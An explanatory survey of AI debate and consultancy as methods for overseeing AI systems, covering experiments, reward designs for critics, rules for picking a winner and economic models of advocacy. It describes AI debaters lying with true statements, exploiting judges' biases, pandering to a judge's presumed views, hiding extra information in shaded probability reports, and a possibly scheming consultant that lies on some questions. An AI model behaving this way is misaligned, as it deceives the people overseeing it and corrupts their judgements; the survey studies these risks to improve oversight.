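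Suppose a confused judge must decide whether an odd number of three switches are on. All three are on, so the answer is yes, but the judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being on. The judge's belief in "odd" starts at 3%, jumps to 98% when a debater reveals the first switch, drops to 1% with the second, and reaches 100% with the third. If each debater has one turn, whoever speaks last wins, whichever side they argue. If the judge instead thinks on and off are equally likely, revealing two switches leaves the belief at exactly 50%, and the best answer is 1/2.

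A debater can stall an honest opponent without saying anything false. For example, two debaters may disagree about whether an experiment's result is sound. It is, and the judge initially gives this a 50% probability. The honest debater can raise the probability to nearly 100% by revealing that another laboratory replicated the result. The other debater can lower it to nearly 0 by revealing that a sensor failed, unless the honest debater reveals that a backup sensor recorded the data. Failures and backups are both so rare that the judge gave them no weight at first. With one turn, the honest debater can either mention the replication and leave the failure unanswered, or mention the backup and leave the judge at 50%. With two turns, it can do both. But if explaining the failure away takes five facts, the honest debater needs five turns to answer one turn by the other debater.

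Kovařík and Carey suggest a warning sign based on this model. If swapping the order of the speakers greatly changes their rewards, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

Order doesn't matter when the features are independent pieces of evidence for and against an answer. Each piece then shifts the logarithm of the judge's odds by a fixed amount, and each debater reveals its strongest evidence first. A short debate therefore undervalues a case made up of many small points. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, one side has items with strengths 2, 1 and 1, and the other has a single item with strength 2. All the evidence together supports an 88% probability that the first side is right, but the judge is still at 50% after one turn each, at 73% after two and at 88% only after three.

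Real debaters can make a broad claim and have their opponent hold them to it, but feature debates leave this out. The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests this matters a lot. When the dishonest player did not have to name its false digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four.

### True answers that are hard to defend

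The three-switch question illustrates an objection that Hubinger (2020) raises in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A debater that can choose its position will defend the one most likely to win. Some positions may be harder to defend for reasons unrelated to truth, for instance because an argument with more parts gives the opponent more to attack. Hubinger expects the truth to lose in some of these cases.

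For example, suppose the true explanation of a fall in crime involves five causes, and the opponent has a 10% chance of discrediting each one. The whole explanation survives with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A debater would do better with a false explanation that has one cause and survives 65% of the time. To keep debates short, Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, but this rule makes the problem worse.

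In a real example from the digit experiment, the rules made "8" an easy answer to defend, whether or not it was true. Successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The players could reveal only the bright pixels that make up the digit, so an honest player defending a 5 could not show the dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

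If some falsehoods are easier to defend than the truth, a debater that is free to choose its answer has an incentive to choose one of them. A more capable debater would be better at finding those falsehoods. Hubinger suggests that cross-examination might help. A debater could question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, in front of the judge. That should make it harder for a liar to change its story, but it is less clear how it would help a debater defend a true answer that has many parts.

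Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested a related claim, that positions are easier to defend when the debater believes them. They asked four language models about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model as the judge, and were more persuasive when they defended their own views. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for both sides, it gave higher ratings to the arguments against that model's own view, particularly for clarity and relevance.

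This is some evidence that sincerity has an advantage, but weak evidence that truth does, because many of the questions had no correct answer. The judge may also have shared many of the debaters' opinions, which would itself have helped a sincere debater.

### Does the verdict follow the exchange?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares people and AI models as judges of the same kind of debate. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on topics such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended their assigned statements in three turns each of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. Of the study's 507 human participants, 92 judged only this basic version of debate.

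| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Among the people, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way.

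The researchers wanted to know whether debate improves judgement, but a debater's reward depends only on the final verdict. One debater always defended the true statement, so the judge's final accuracy is also the true side's win rate. The true side won 57.6% of the 92 human judgements, a sample too small to rule out an even contest. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have judged less accurately after reading the debates, but the true side still won 79% of the time. Its verdicts would therefore have rewarded the true side more often than the human judges' verdicts would.

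However, the AI judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, and oversight is meant for questions where the judge lacks such knowledge. Even a judge with that knowledge can do badly. Gemma chose the true statement 72.3% of the time on its own, but after the debates the true side won slightly less than half the time.

The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has achieved controlled nuclear fusion. When the belief was false, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. When the belief was true, the figures were 91.4% and 93.4%. The verdict depended far more on the starting belief than on the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat more open to correction. When it began with a false belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told these judges both to answer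 from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so some of them may have been acting out the belief they were given.

People who began with a mistaken general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. That is a large correction, but the false side still won more often than not in this group of 45. A debater facing such a judge has a reason to defend what the judge already believes.

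A more capable judge may help. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), models debated questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The judge's performance rose with its general capability, while the debaters' performance stayed constant.

Style can also influence the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. In most versions, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement. The rewritten speeches were longer, used more jargon, contained logical fallacies or put more emphasis on information the judge had seen early on. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side whose speeches were rewritten, whether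 that side was right or wrong. This may overstate the typical effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

If both sides can use these tricks equally well, the tricks may cancel out and leave the true answer with its advantage. But a debater with the true answer also wins more often by using them. Honest argument therefore requires more than T > F. An honest case for the true answer also has to beat a manipulative case for the same answer, and it did not in this experiment.

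Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which is a warning sign by the standard that Kovařík and Carey propose. However, the true side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could partly reflect which mysteries were easier.

Debaters would have some freedom even if the judge ignored style. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many selections of true claims can win the same debate. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a series of probabilities and can shade each one slightly without losing. The shading conveys information about something outside the debate, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The debater still gives the correct answer, and each report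 is as accurate as the rules require, but the debater can choose what else the judge comes to believe.

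## Letting debaters choose which answer to defend

The argument for competition depends on debaters choosing their own answers, but in most debate experiments the answers have been assigned. A debater assigned an answer it knows is wrong has to either concede or mislead the judge, possibly using only true statements. If answers are assigned at random, debaters spend about half of their training defending wrong ones.

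Carro and colleagues point out that honesty depends on what the debater believes. A debater that believes a wrong answer can defend it honestly, but a debater assigned the correct answer has to argue dishonestly if it thinks that answer is wrong.

Assigned positions can also conflict with a model's earlier training. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had been fine-tuned to be truthful. The researchers worried that both would drift towards the same position and state it in different words, so they required every argument to fit a general stance. For example, a debater defending a false claim about American aviation policy had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed.

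*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues for free choice. In a discussion of the post, Julian Michael, who worked on some of the earlier experiments, explained why they assigned positions. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and picks its own side, a judge can agree with it every time and be right 90% of the time without reading the arguments. Random assignment lowers that baseline to 50%, so any accuracy above it comes from the arguments, and the results of different methods can be compared directly. Michael did not intend people to answer real questions by consulting an AI that defends a random answer. In real debate training, he expects the reward for winning to influence the choice of answer too, so that a system proposes whichever answer it predicts is most likely to convince the judge.

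### Open consultancy

Roger imagines a developer who has a question with two possible answers, a trusted judge who is not an expert, and an expert AI that can't be trusted. The AI may even be scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The AI's reward is the probability the judge assigns to the answer it defended. Ordinary consultancy assigns that answer at random, while open consultancy lets the AI choose it. After training, the developer asks the AI which answer it would defend and accepts that answer without using the judge.

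This can work because training rewards the AI for picking the side it can argue more convincingly. As before, T is the judge's chance of accepting the best case for the true answer, and F is the same for the false answer, but now there is no opponent. An AI that has learned to maximise its reward and can predict T and F will pick the true answer whenever T > F, whatever its other goals.

For example, suppose T is 0.7 and F is 0.5 on 80% of questions, and the two are reversed on the other 20%. With an assigned consultant, the judge is right when accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one:

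Ordinary questions: (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60

Reversed questions: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40

All questions: (0.8 × 0.60) + (0.2 × 0.40) = 0.56

An open consultant picks the correct side on every ordinary question and the wrong side on every reversed one, so its picks are right 80% of the time.

The judge is no better than before. If the developer followed the judge's verdicts on the open consultant's arguments, the developer would get the right answer only 62% of the time, because the judge rejects 30% of the correct answers. Using the answer the consultant chose avoids these errors.

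On the reversed questions, a consultant that knows the correct answer always lies. It earns 0.7 on average for these lies, the same as it earns for honest arguments on the other questions, so the developer can't detect the lies from the rewards. If 60% of questions were reversed, open consultancy would be right 40% of the time and assigned consultancy 48%. Roger replies that a developer who knew the judge's opinion was worthless on a question should toss a coin instead of asking an AI, but it is hard to know which questions those are.

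The consultant may also be unable to tell which questions are reversed, and this makes it more honest. It then expects 0.66 for defending the truth and 0.54 for defending a falsehood, so it always defends the truth and its picks are always right. When it learns to recognise the reversed questions, accuracy falls to 80%. Roger gives a more extreme example, in which the AI supports its answers with quotations but the judge understands only the few that are in Spanish. A debate would be right only about half the time, since the judge usually has to guess. An open consultant that doesn't know about the language problem does best by always defending the correct answer, in case the judge understands.

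An open consultant, which chooses its side, can also work out the answer first and then defend it. This helps, for example, when a question depends on a long calculation whose result nobody can guess. A consultant assigned a side would undermine its own case half the time by showing its calculation, so it has a reason not to calculate at all.

Roger observes that open consultancy is nearly the same as ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model also chooses its answer and tries to make it appealing. This is a reason for caution, because Wen and colleagues found that such training made wrong answers more convincing. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the one-player baseline, which was also close to a trained open consultant, learned to exploit the judge.

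Improving the judge during training causes another problem, because the judge may learn that the consultant usually picks the right side and start giving every argument the highest score. The consultant then has nothing to learn from. Roger's solution is to train the judge on randomly assigned arguments, using similar questions with known answers, so that it ignores the fact that the consultant chose its side.

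### Is one speaker enough?

Akbir Khan, another debate researcher, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on whether the judge hears it alone or beside a competing argument. He said he could write a plausible proof that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and that a non-expert who read only one might accept it. A judge in a debate would see both and have to choose between them.

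Such a judge resembles the credulous one that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagined, whose T and F are equally high, so a lone consultant has no reason to prefer the truth. In a debate, each debater can at least point out errors in the other's proof, though this doesn't guarantee that the truth wins.

The objection applies directly to one of Roger's arguments for preferring open consultancy to debate. He imagines that the case for the correct answer is slightly more convincing on average, but that luck has a much larger effect on how convincing each case is. If the average advantage is a tenth of the standard deviation of this luck, comparing the two cases picks the correct answer only about 53% of the time. An open consultant trained on many questions learns that defending the correct answer earns slightly more reward on average, and therefore always defends it. But this calculation assumes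 that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either is. Roger calls that assumption unrealistic, and Khan replies that the interaction between arguments is the main point of debate.

Roger agreed that debate would probably work better than open consultancy for very capable AIs, largely because arguments interact, but said experiments were needed to find out when this starts to matter. He also accepted that he may have overstated the advantage of open consultancy over assigned consultancy. His post suggests a compromise called distilled debate, in which a model learns to predict who would win a debate and the developer takes the predicted winner's answer. This keeps the benefit of rebuttals and reduces the effect of the judge's random errors, but nobody reads the arguments before accepting the answer.

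In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared the two open methods on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultant and both debaters, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The researchers treated the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly as its choice. That answer was correct on 88% of questions about an article the judge couldn't see, 84% of text questions with no hidden article, and 71% of questions with images.

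The judges found the lone consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at spotting the model's wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Because the model was usually right, the judges were no more accurate overall with debate than with the consultant. They were more accurate with the consultant on the hidden-article questions, and on the others debate roughly matched it only with the strongest judge. For training, however, accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting right ones, because it rewards the model's existing mistakes.

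These results support Khan's view that a lone speaker's success may have little to do with the truth. But the questions the model got wrong were probably harder than average, which would make its errors harder for any judge to spot. Kenton and colleagues also didn't train the model to be convincing. They reused transcripts from debates and consultancies with assigned answers, keeping the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. The experiment therefore tested whether a judge can correct a model's sincere mistakes, whereas Roger's argument is about a model that knows the answer and might lie.

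### Choosing what the judge already believes

In their study of moral dilemmas and contested opinions, Carro and colleagues tested whether a debater that can choose its answer will choose the one the judge already believes. They told the model about a judge who was likely to disagree with its own view, then asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, when a model put duty above revenge, they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

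When Carro and colleagues described the judge, all four models often switched to the side that judge would favour. They rarely abandoned their own view when given no description. Having an opponent did not reliably prevent switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as lone consultants, but GPT-4o and o3 switched more often when they expected a debate.

Switching may have been a poor strategy. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and wasn't playing the vindictive character, and the models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. But the models didn't know that the description of the judge was false, and Carro and colleagues hadn't trained them on the verdicts. With training, a model could learn its judge's real views. This judge also had stable preferences. Across repeated debates and consultancies on the same dilemma, it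 chose the same side between 78% and 86% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Since many of the questions had no correct answer, the experiment can't show how often pandering would have led to a false answer.

### What the critic has to defend

When the proposer chooses its answer, the experimenter still has to decide what the critic may do. The critic could be limited to attacking the proposer's answer, for example, or it could be required to name an answer of its own. A set of image experiments from August 2026 compared different rules for the critic, using an improved version of Irving and colleagues' digit game.

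In these experiments, a program divides an image into 36 cells and the judge, a small neural network, sees only four of them. The proposer says what the image shows, and the two players then choose the cells. A computer works out the best moves, so no language models or written arguments are involved. Let J(a) be the probability that the judge gives to the proposer's answer after seeing the cells, and J(b) the probability for the critic's answer. The experimenters tried three rules:

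- **Pure attack.** The critic has no answer of its own. The proposer's score is J(a), and the critic tries to make it as low as possible.
- **Early commitment.** The critic names an answer before the players reveal any cells. The proposer's score is J(a) − J(b), and the critic's is the negative of this.
- **Late commitment.** The scores are the same, but the critic names its answer only after seeing all four cells.

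A critic who only has to attack can cast doubt on a correct answer without offering a better one. This could leave the judge with too little confidence in good answers.

Early commitment was meant to fix this, but it has a serious flaw because it can leave the players with no reason to show the judge anything useful. Suppose the proposer says an image shows a 3. If both players chose the best cells to reveal, the judge would end up giving 70% to 3 and 20% to 8. A critic that says 8 would therefore score 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. If the critic also says 3, J(a) and J(b) are the same, so both players score 0 whichever cells they reveal. The critic agrees with the proposer because 0 is better than −0.5.

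Under late commitment, the critic can still agree and score 0, but it doesn't have to decide until the end. It therefore looks for cells that make some other answer more likely than 3. If it raises the probability of 8 to 50% and lowers that of 3 to 45%, it answers 8 and scores 0.05. The proposer has to choose cells that prevent this, so the choice of cells still matters to both players.

The experimenters first tested all three rules with judges that kept learning during the game. After each round, the judge learned the true answer and adjusted to the way the players chose cells. On handwritten digits, when each player revealed two cells in a single turn, the results were:

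| Rule | Judge correct, answers hidden | Proposer correct, answers hidden | Judge correct, answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | not reported | 94.4% |
| Pure attack | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Early commitment | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Late commitment | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% |

"Answers hidden" means the judge saw the cells but not the players' answers. Here, early commitment made the judge slightly less accurate than a judge shown four random cells, which was right 60.6% of the time. The proposer's answers were still 93.8% correct, so the rule made the cells worse evidence without making the proposer less accurate.

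When the judge could also see the answers, the differences almost disappeared, because the judge had learned to believe the proposer most of the time. The proposer still could not lie freely, because the judge had been trained on the true answers and gave lower scores to some false claims when the cells showed they were false. However, this kind of training needs ground truth, and no version of debate clearly beat consultancy once the judge had been trained this way.

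Debate had a much larger advantage with a frozen judge, one that had learned from random cells and did not adapt to the players. These tests used only the pure-attack rule and covered digits, clothing and photographs, each in an original version and one altered to remove the simplest differences between categories. When the players searched for the best possible cells, the proposer's answers were 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. On the altered digits, for example, the consultant was right 72% of the time and the debate proposer 93%.

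The consultant did badly because it searched so thoroughly that it found rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge. On the altered digits, averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of four cells gave the right answer 94.7% of the time. Across all six versions, debate never beat this average by more than about three percentage points. The experimenters conclude that the critic did little beyond stopping the proposer from exploiting the judge. That is still useful if the judge has weaknesses that training can't remove, as people do. But averaging over random evidence may not work for harder questions, because random sentences from a book are usually less informative than random cells from an image.

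The experimenters recommend letting both debaters give the same answer, and preferably letting them commit to an answer late. Requiring different answers works when the possible answers are the ten digits, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whether two essays or research plans give different answers. Kenton and colleagues had also suggested testing a fully open debate, in which both debaters could defend the same answer.

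### Critics that may agree

Elasky and colleagues gave the critic a simpler choice. The critic reads the proposer's answer, decides whether the solution is correct, and argues for that opinion. It doesn't have to produce its own solution and can't change sides during the debate. They abandoned an earlier version with two proposers because debaters judged only on their own final answers had no reason to respond to each other.

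They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples. In each pair, the stronger model wrote and criticised the solutions and the weaker one judged them. They compared debate with open consultancy using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores poorly even if most solutions are correct. They also checked how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking:

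| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

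Only the first three changes were statistically significant, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, debate lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed its rate of rejecting correct ones. The critics rarely invented objections and more often erred by agreeing with a wrong solution.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Since both conditions were missing from the same pairs, five pairs can't show which one matters more. The successful pairs also included the most capable models, so general ability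 may explain part of the difference.

Argument after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, a judge that saw only the solution and that statement gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One good criticism may therefore be enough for judging a finished answer, though the experiment does not show whether longer debates would be useful in training.

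*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and found gains in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. Worryingly, judges were much less accurate when the critic was wrong. With gpt-oss-120B as the critic, the judge classified about 90% of cases correctly when the critic was right about the solution, but only 56% when it was wrong. The two Qwen pairs showed similar drops. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which could explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were often just approving the critic's opinion.

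Michael said of these results that a critic free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an AI that helps the judge mark answers. He thinks research on oversight needs to test debaters that are trying to win. He also worried that debate might score higher on macro-F1 only because its judges approve fewer answers. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. They repeated the analysis with a measure on which random guessing scores zero however many answers the judge approves, and all five gains remained.

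The larger concern is that they did not train the critic on the judge's verdict. Such training can change a critic's behaviour, as it did in the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where a critic told to confirm correct solutions eventually stopped doing so. If a critic is to remain free to agree, its reward must not penalise agreement.

Elasky and colleagues plan to test one. When the proposer and critic disagree, the winner gains and the loser loses. When they agree, neither receives anything, unless both are wrong, in which case both lose. Suppose the amounts are 1 and −1, the solution is correct, and a made-up objection would convince the judge with probability p. The critic's average rewards are then:

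| Critic's choice | Paid 1 − r | Planned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the correct solution | 0 | 0 |
| Invent an objection | p | 2p − 1 |

Inventing an objection is worthwhile under the usual reward if it has any chance of success, but under the planned reward only if it succeeds more than half the time.

The same change can discourage honest criticism. If the solution is wrong and the judge accepts a valid objection only 40% of the time, the critic loses 0.2 on average by objecting, so it would do better to stay quiet and receive 0, unless someone discovers that both debaters were wrong. A developer with an answer key can always discover this, and could even reward the critic directly for being right. Without an answer key, the judge has to notice an error that neither debater has mentioned.

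## Rules for deciding who won

Debaters who want to win will do whatever the judge's rule rewards, so a developer can work on the rule rather than on their motives. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask how well the best rule can perform when each debater cares only about winning.

In their model, the judge doesn't know the true state of the world. That state limits which arguments each debater can make, because nobody can present evidence that doesn't exist. The debaters each make one move at the same time, and a move may contain several pieces of evidence. Before the debate, the judge publicly commits to a rule that fixes each side's chance of winning for every possible pair of moves. One side deserves to win, but the judge can't tell which. The rule's error is the probability that the wrong side wins when both play as well as they can.

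### The minimum-wage example

A politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have more often come with rising or falling productivity. Two economists know the whole historical record, and each wants a particular answer. The politician has time to check only eight precedents, so each economist must present four. An economist who submits a precedent that doesn't support their side loses immediately.

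The politician believes that one side has 32 valid precedents and the other has 8, but doesn't know which side has more. Each side can easily produce four, so the politician learns nothing from just checking those eight.

Heckett and Conitzer's solution is to favour some precedents for an arbitrary reason. For example, the politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. If one precedent in five comes from such a country, the stronger economist has about six and can probably fill all four places, while the weaker one has one or two. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but someone with more evidence to choose from can meet an arbitrary demand more easily.

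A random ranking does this more thoroughly. The politician recognises 200 historical periods, which form about 65 million possible sets of four. The politician makes a single list in random order, in which every set appears once for each economist, and announces that the higher-ranked submission wins. Each economist then does best by submitting the valid set that ranks highest for that economist.

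The stronger economist can form 35,960 sets from its 32 precedents, and the weaker one can form 70 from its 8. Each of these 36,030 sets is equally likely to have the highest rank, so the weaker side wins with probability

70 ÷ 36,030 ≈ 0.2%

With only one precedent each, the weaker side would win 8 times in 40. Asking for more precedents helps because the number of possible sets grows much faster for the side with more evidence:

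| Precedents each side presents | Sets available to the stronger side | Sets available to the weaker side | Weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

The rule is much less reliable when the evidence is nearly balanced. If the two sides had 22 and 18 precedents, the weaker side would win about 29% of the time.

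The economists also have to find their best sets. If the stronger one looks through only a hundredth of its sets while the weaker one looks through all 70 of its own, the weaker side's chance of winning rises from 0.2% to about 16%. The result therefore depends on how much evidence each debater can find, which reflects its ability as well as the truth. Heckett and Conitzer leave open the question of when debaters would respond well to a rule too large to write out in full.

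### How small the error can be

The ranking rule works even if neither debater knows what evidence the other has. If the right side has w possible moves and the wrong side has l, the error is at most

l ÷ (w + l)

A hundredfold advantage gives an error of about 1%. Heckett and Conitzer also construct cases with private knowledge where every rule has an error of at least l ÷ (2w), or 0.5% for the same advantage, so no rule can do much better than the ranking in general.

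If the debaters know each other's options, the judge can use a different rule. The politician randomly highlights about 0.45% of the sets for each economist. A highlighted set beats one that isn't highlighted, and the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide the winner for every pair of highlighted sets. On average, the stronger economist has 162 highlighted sets and the weaker one has 0.3. Even if the weaker economist has one or two, the stronger one can almost certainly find a set that beats them.

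The error is then below 0.0035%. As the right side's advantage w ÷ l grows, the error falls faster than any fixed power of that ratio. But when the advantage is small, knowing the opponent's options may not be enough. If the right side has only one and a half times as many moves, in some cases every rule has an error of at least one sixth.

Having more arguments can hurt the right side when neither side is told which arguments the other has. Suppose the moves are rock, paper and scissors. The wrong side always has just one of them, and the right side has only the move that beats it. The right side then always wins under the ordinary rules of the game. If the right side has all three moves, it can no longer infer the opponent's move from its own, and every rule for deciding the winner has an error of at least one sixth.

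Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists, one with no error, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed rule reasonably quickly, but no known method can quickly determine in every case whether a perfect one exists. A judge who accepts a small error can often avoid this problem, because the random rules above are easy to construct. The harder practical difficulty is that the calculation requires a list of every possible state and every argument available in it, which nobody could write for a debate in ordinary language.

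### When false evidence gets through

The minimum-wage example assumes the politician catches every false precedent. Suppose instead the politician catches 90%, and the stronger economist remains honest. The weaker economist can combine three genuine precedents with a false one from any of the other 192 periods. This gives it 10,752 sets to choose from instead of 70, and the best of them outranks the stronger economist's best set 23% of the time. Because the politician misses the false precedent one time in ten, the weaker economist wins about 2.3% of the time, over ten times as often as it would by being honest.

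Losing at once does little to deter a debater that was almost certain to lose anyway. In this example, the politician would have to catch more than 99% of false precedents before honesty could be the better strategy. A heavier penalty would help, but it has to be separate from the verdict, because a debater rewarded only for the verdict can't do worse than lose.

In the cases debate is meant for, the judge often can't check the evidence alone, so more false claims are likely to get through.

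### When the truth has fewer arguments

The rule also assumes that the side that deserves to win has more arguments. This is true by definition in the minimum-wage example, because the question is which side has more precedents, but it is often false elsewhere. For example, a mathematical conjecture may hold in millions of known cases and fail in one. Its defender would have millions of valid examples and the opponent only one, so a ranking of examples would almost always favour the false conjecture.

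Suppose the false side has the 32 precedents on one question in ten. The ranking rule then picks the wrong side on about 10% of questions, however precisely it measures the amount of evidence. A judge could let a counterexample win automatically, but the judge would then have to know which arguments are decisive, and a random ranking was attractive because it didn't require that.

Counting arguments is also difficult when debaters write their own. A language model can state one point in many ways, so the judge needs to decide which statements are separate arguments.

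### Competition between interested parties

Economists studied related problems long before AI debate. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who want to influence the decision. These people can withhold information, but the decision-maker can verify whatever they reveal.

For example, a company may want a regulator to approve a drug and can choose which of its trials to show. If the regulator knows how many trials there were and what the company wants, it can assume that every missing trial went badly for the drug. The company therefore has a reason to show any trial that went better than the regulator would assume, and the regulator can learn all the results without hearing from a rival. Milgrom and Roberts call a decision-maker who reasons this way sophisticated.

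An unsophisticated regulator learns only what someone shows it (Beniers, Dur and Swank describe the distinction in *Sequential Advocacy*, 2003). Competition can help, because a rival that wants the drug rejected will show the bad trials. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full disclosure requires that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally enough for an unsophisticated decision-maker, but it can replace both sophistication and prior knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

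In a zero-sum debate, a fact that hurts one debater helps the other, who therefore has a reason to reveal it. This is probably the best economic case for making debate zero-sum. However, a debater must be able to reveal the fact within the debate, and in feature debates this isn't possible when the answer depends on too many features. Disclosure may also be costly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that a decision-maker can then be worse off with more informants, because one may disclose less when another discloses more.

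### Paying advocates to look for evidence

In Milgrom and Roberts's problem, the parties already have the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) considers people who have to be paid to look for it. As Beniers and colleagues explain the argument, the decision-maker can't base pay on the quality of the evidence, because outsiders can't verify it, so pay has to depend on the decision.

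Suppose a government could expand a programme, cut it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for expansion, for cuts, for both or for neither. Each search for evidence takes effort and succeeds half the time. If there is evidence on both sides, the two findings cancel out and the government changes nothing.

A single investigator who is paid for any change to the programme can earn the payment half the time by searching on one side only. Searching on both sides also produces evidence on exactly one side half the time, so the second search doesn't increase the investigator's pay. If the government instead paid for leaving the programme alone, the investigator could earn the money without searching.

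With two investigators, the government can pay one only if the decision is to expand and the other only if the decision is to cut. An investigator who searches wins a quarter of the time, when they find evidence and the other doesn't, and one who doesn't search never wins. If a search costs 1, a payment of 4 for winning covers the cost, and both sides get investigated.

Beniers and colleagues point out that if one investigator has already found evidence, the best the other can achieve is no change, so the other will stop searching unless paid for that result. But paying for no change also pays investigators who do nothing when neither side finds anything. They solve this by having the investigators work in turn, so that the second one's pay can depend on what the first found. The same problem arises with critics, so a developer could reward a critic for reducing a strong case to a draw, but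 not for a draw when the proposer had no case.

The advocacy argument explains why it may be worth having one system look for reasons to accept an answer and another look for reasons to reject it, but not why either would be honest. In Beniers and colleagues' version, the investigators can't forge or conceal evidence, so the payments only have to produce effort.

### Which reply counts as an answer

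Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study what a listener should do when there is too little time to hear all the evidence. Five aspects of a question each favour one of two sides, and the side with at least three should win. Both debaters know all five aspects. They can't lie, but the listener has time for only two arguments. There are 32 possible states, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of them lead the listener to the wrong decision:

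| Rule | Mistakes in 32 states |
|---|---|
| One debater wins by showing any two aspects in its favour | 10 |
| One debater wins by showing two aspects from the group 1, 2, 3 or both from the group 4, 5 | 4 |
| Both debaters show one aspect at the same time (best rule) | 5 |
| One debater shows an aspect and the other replies with one (best rule) | 3 |

The second rule works because any three aspects must include two from the same group. A debater who deserves to win therefore always wins, and a debater with only two aspects wins only if both are in the same group.

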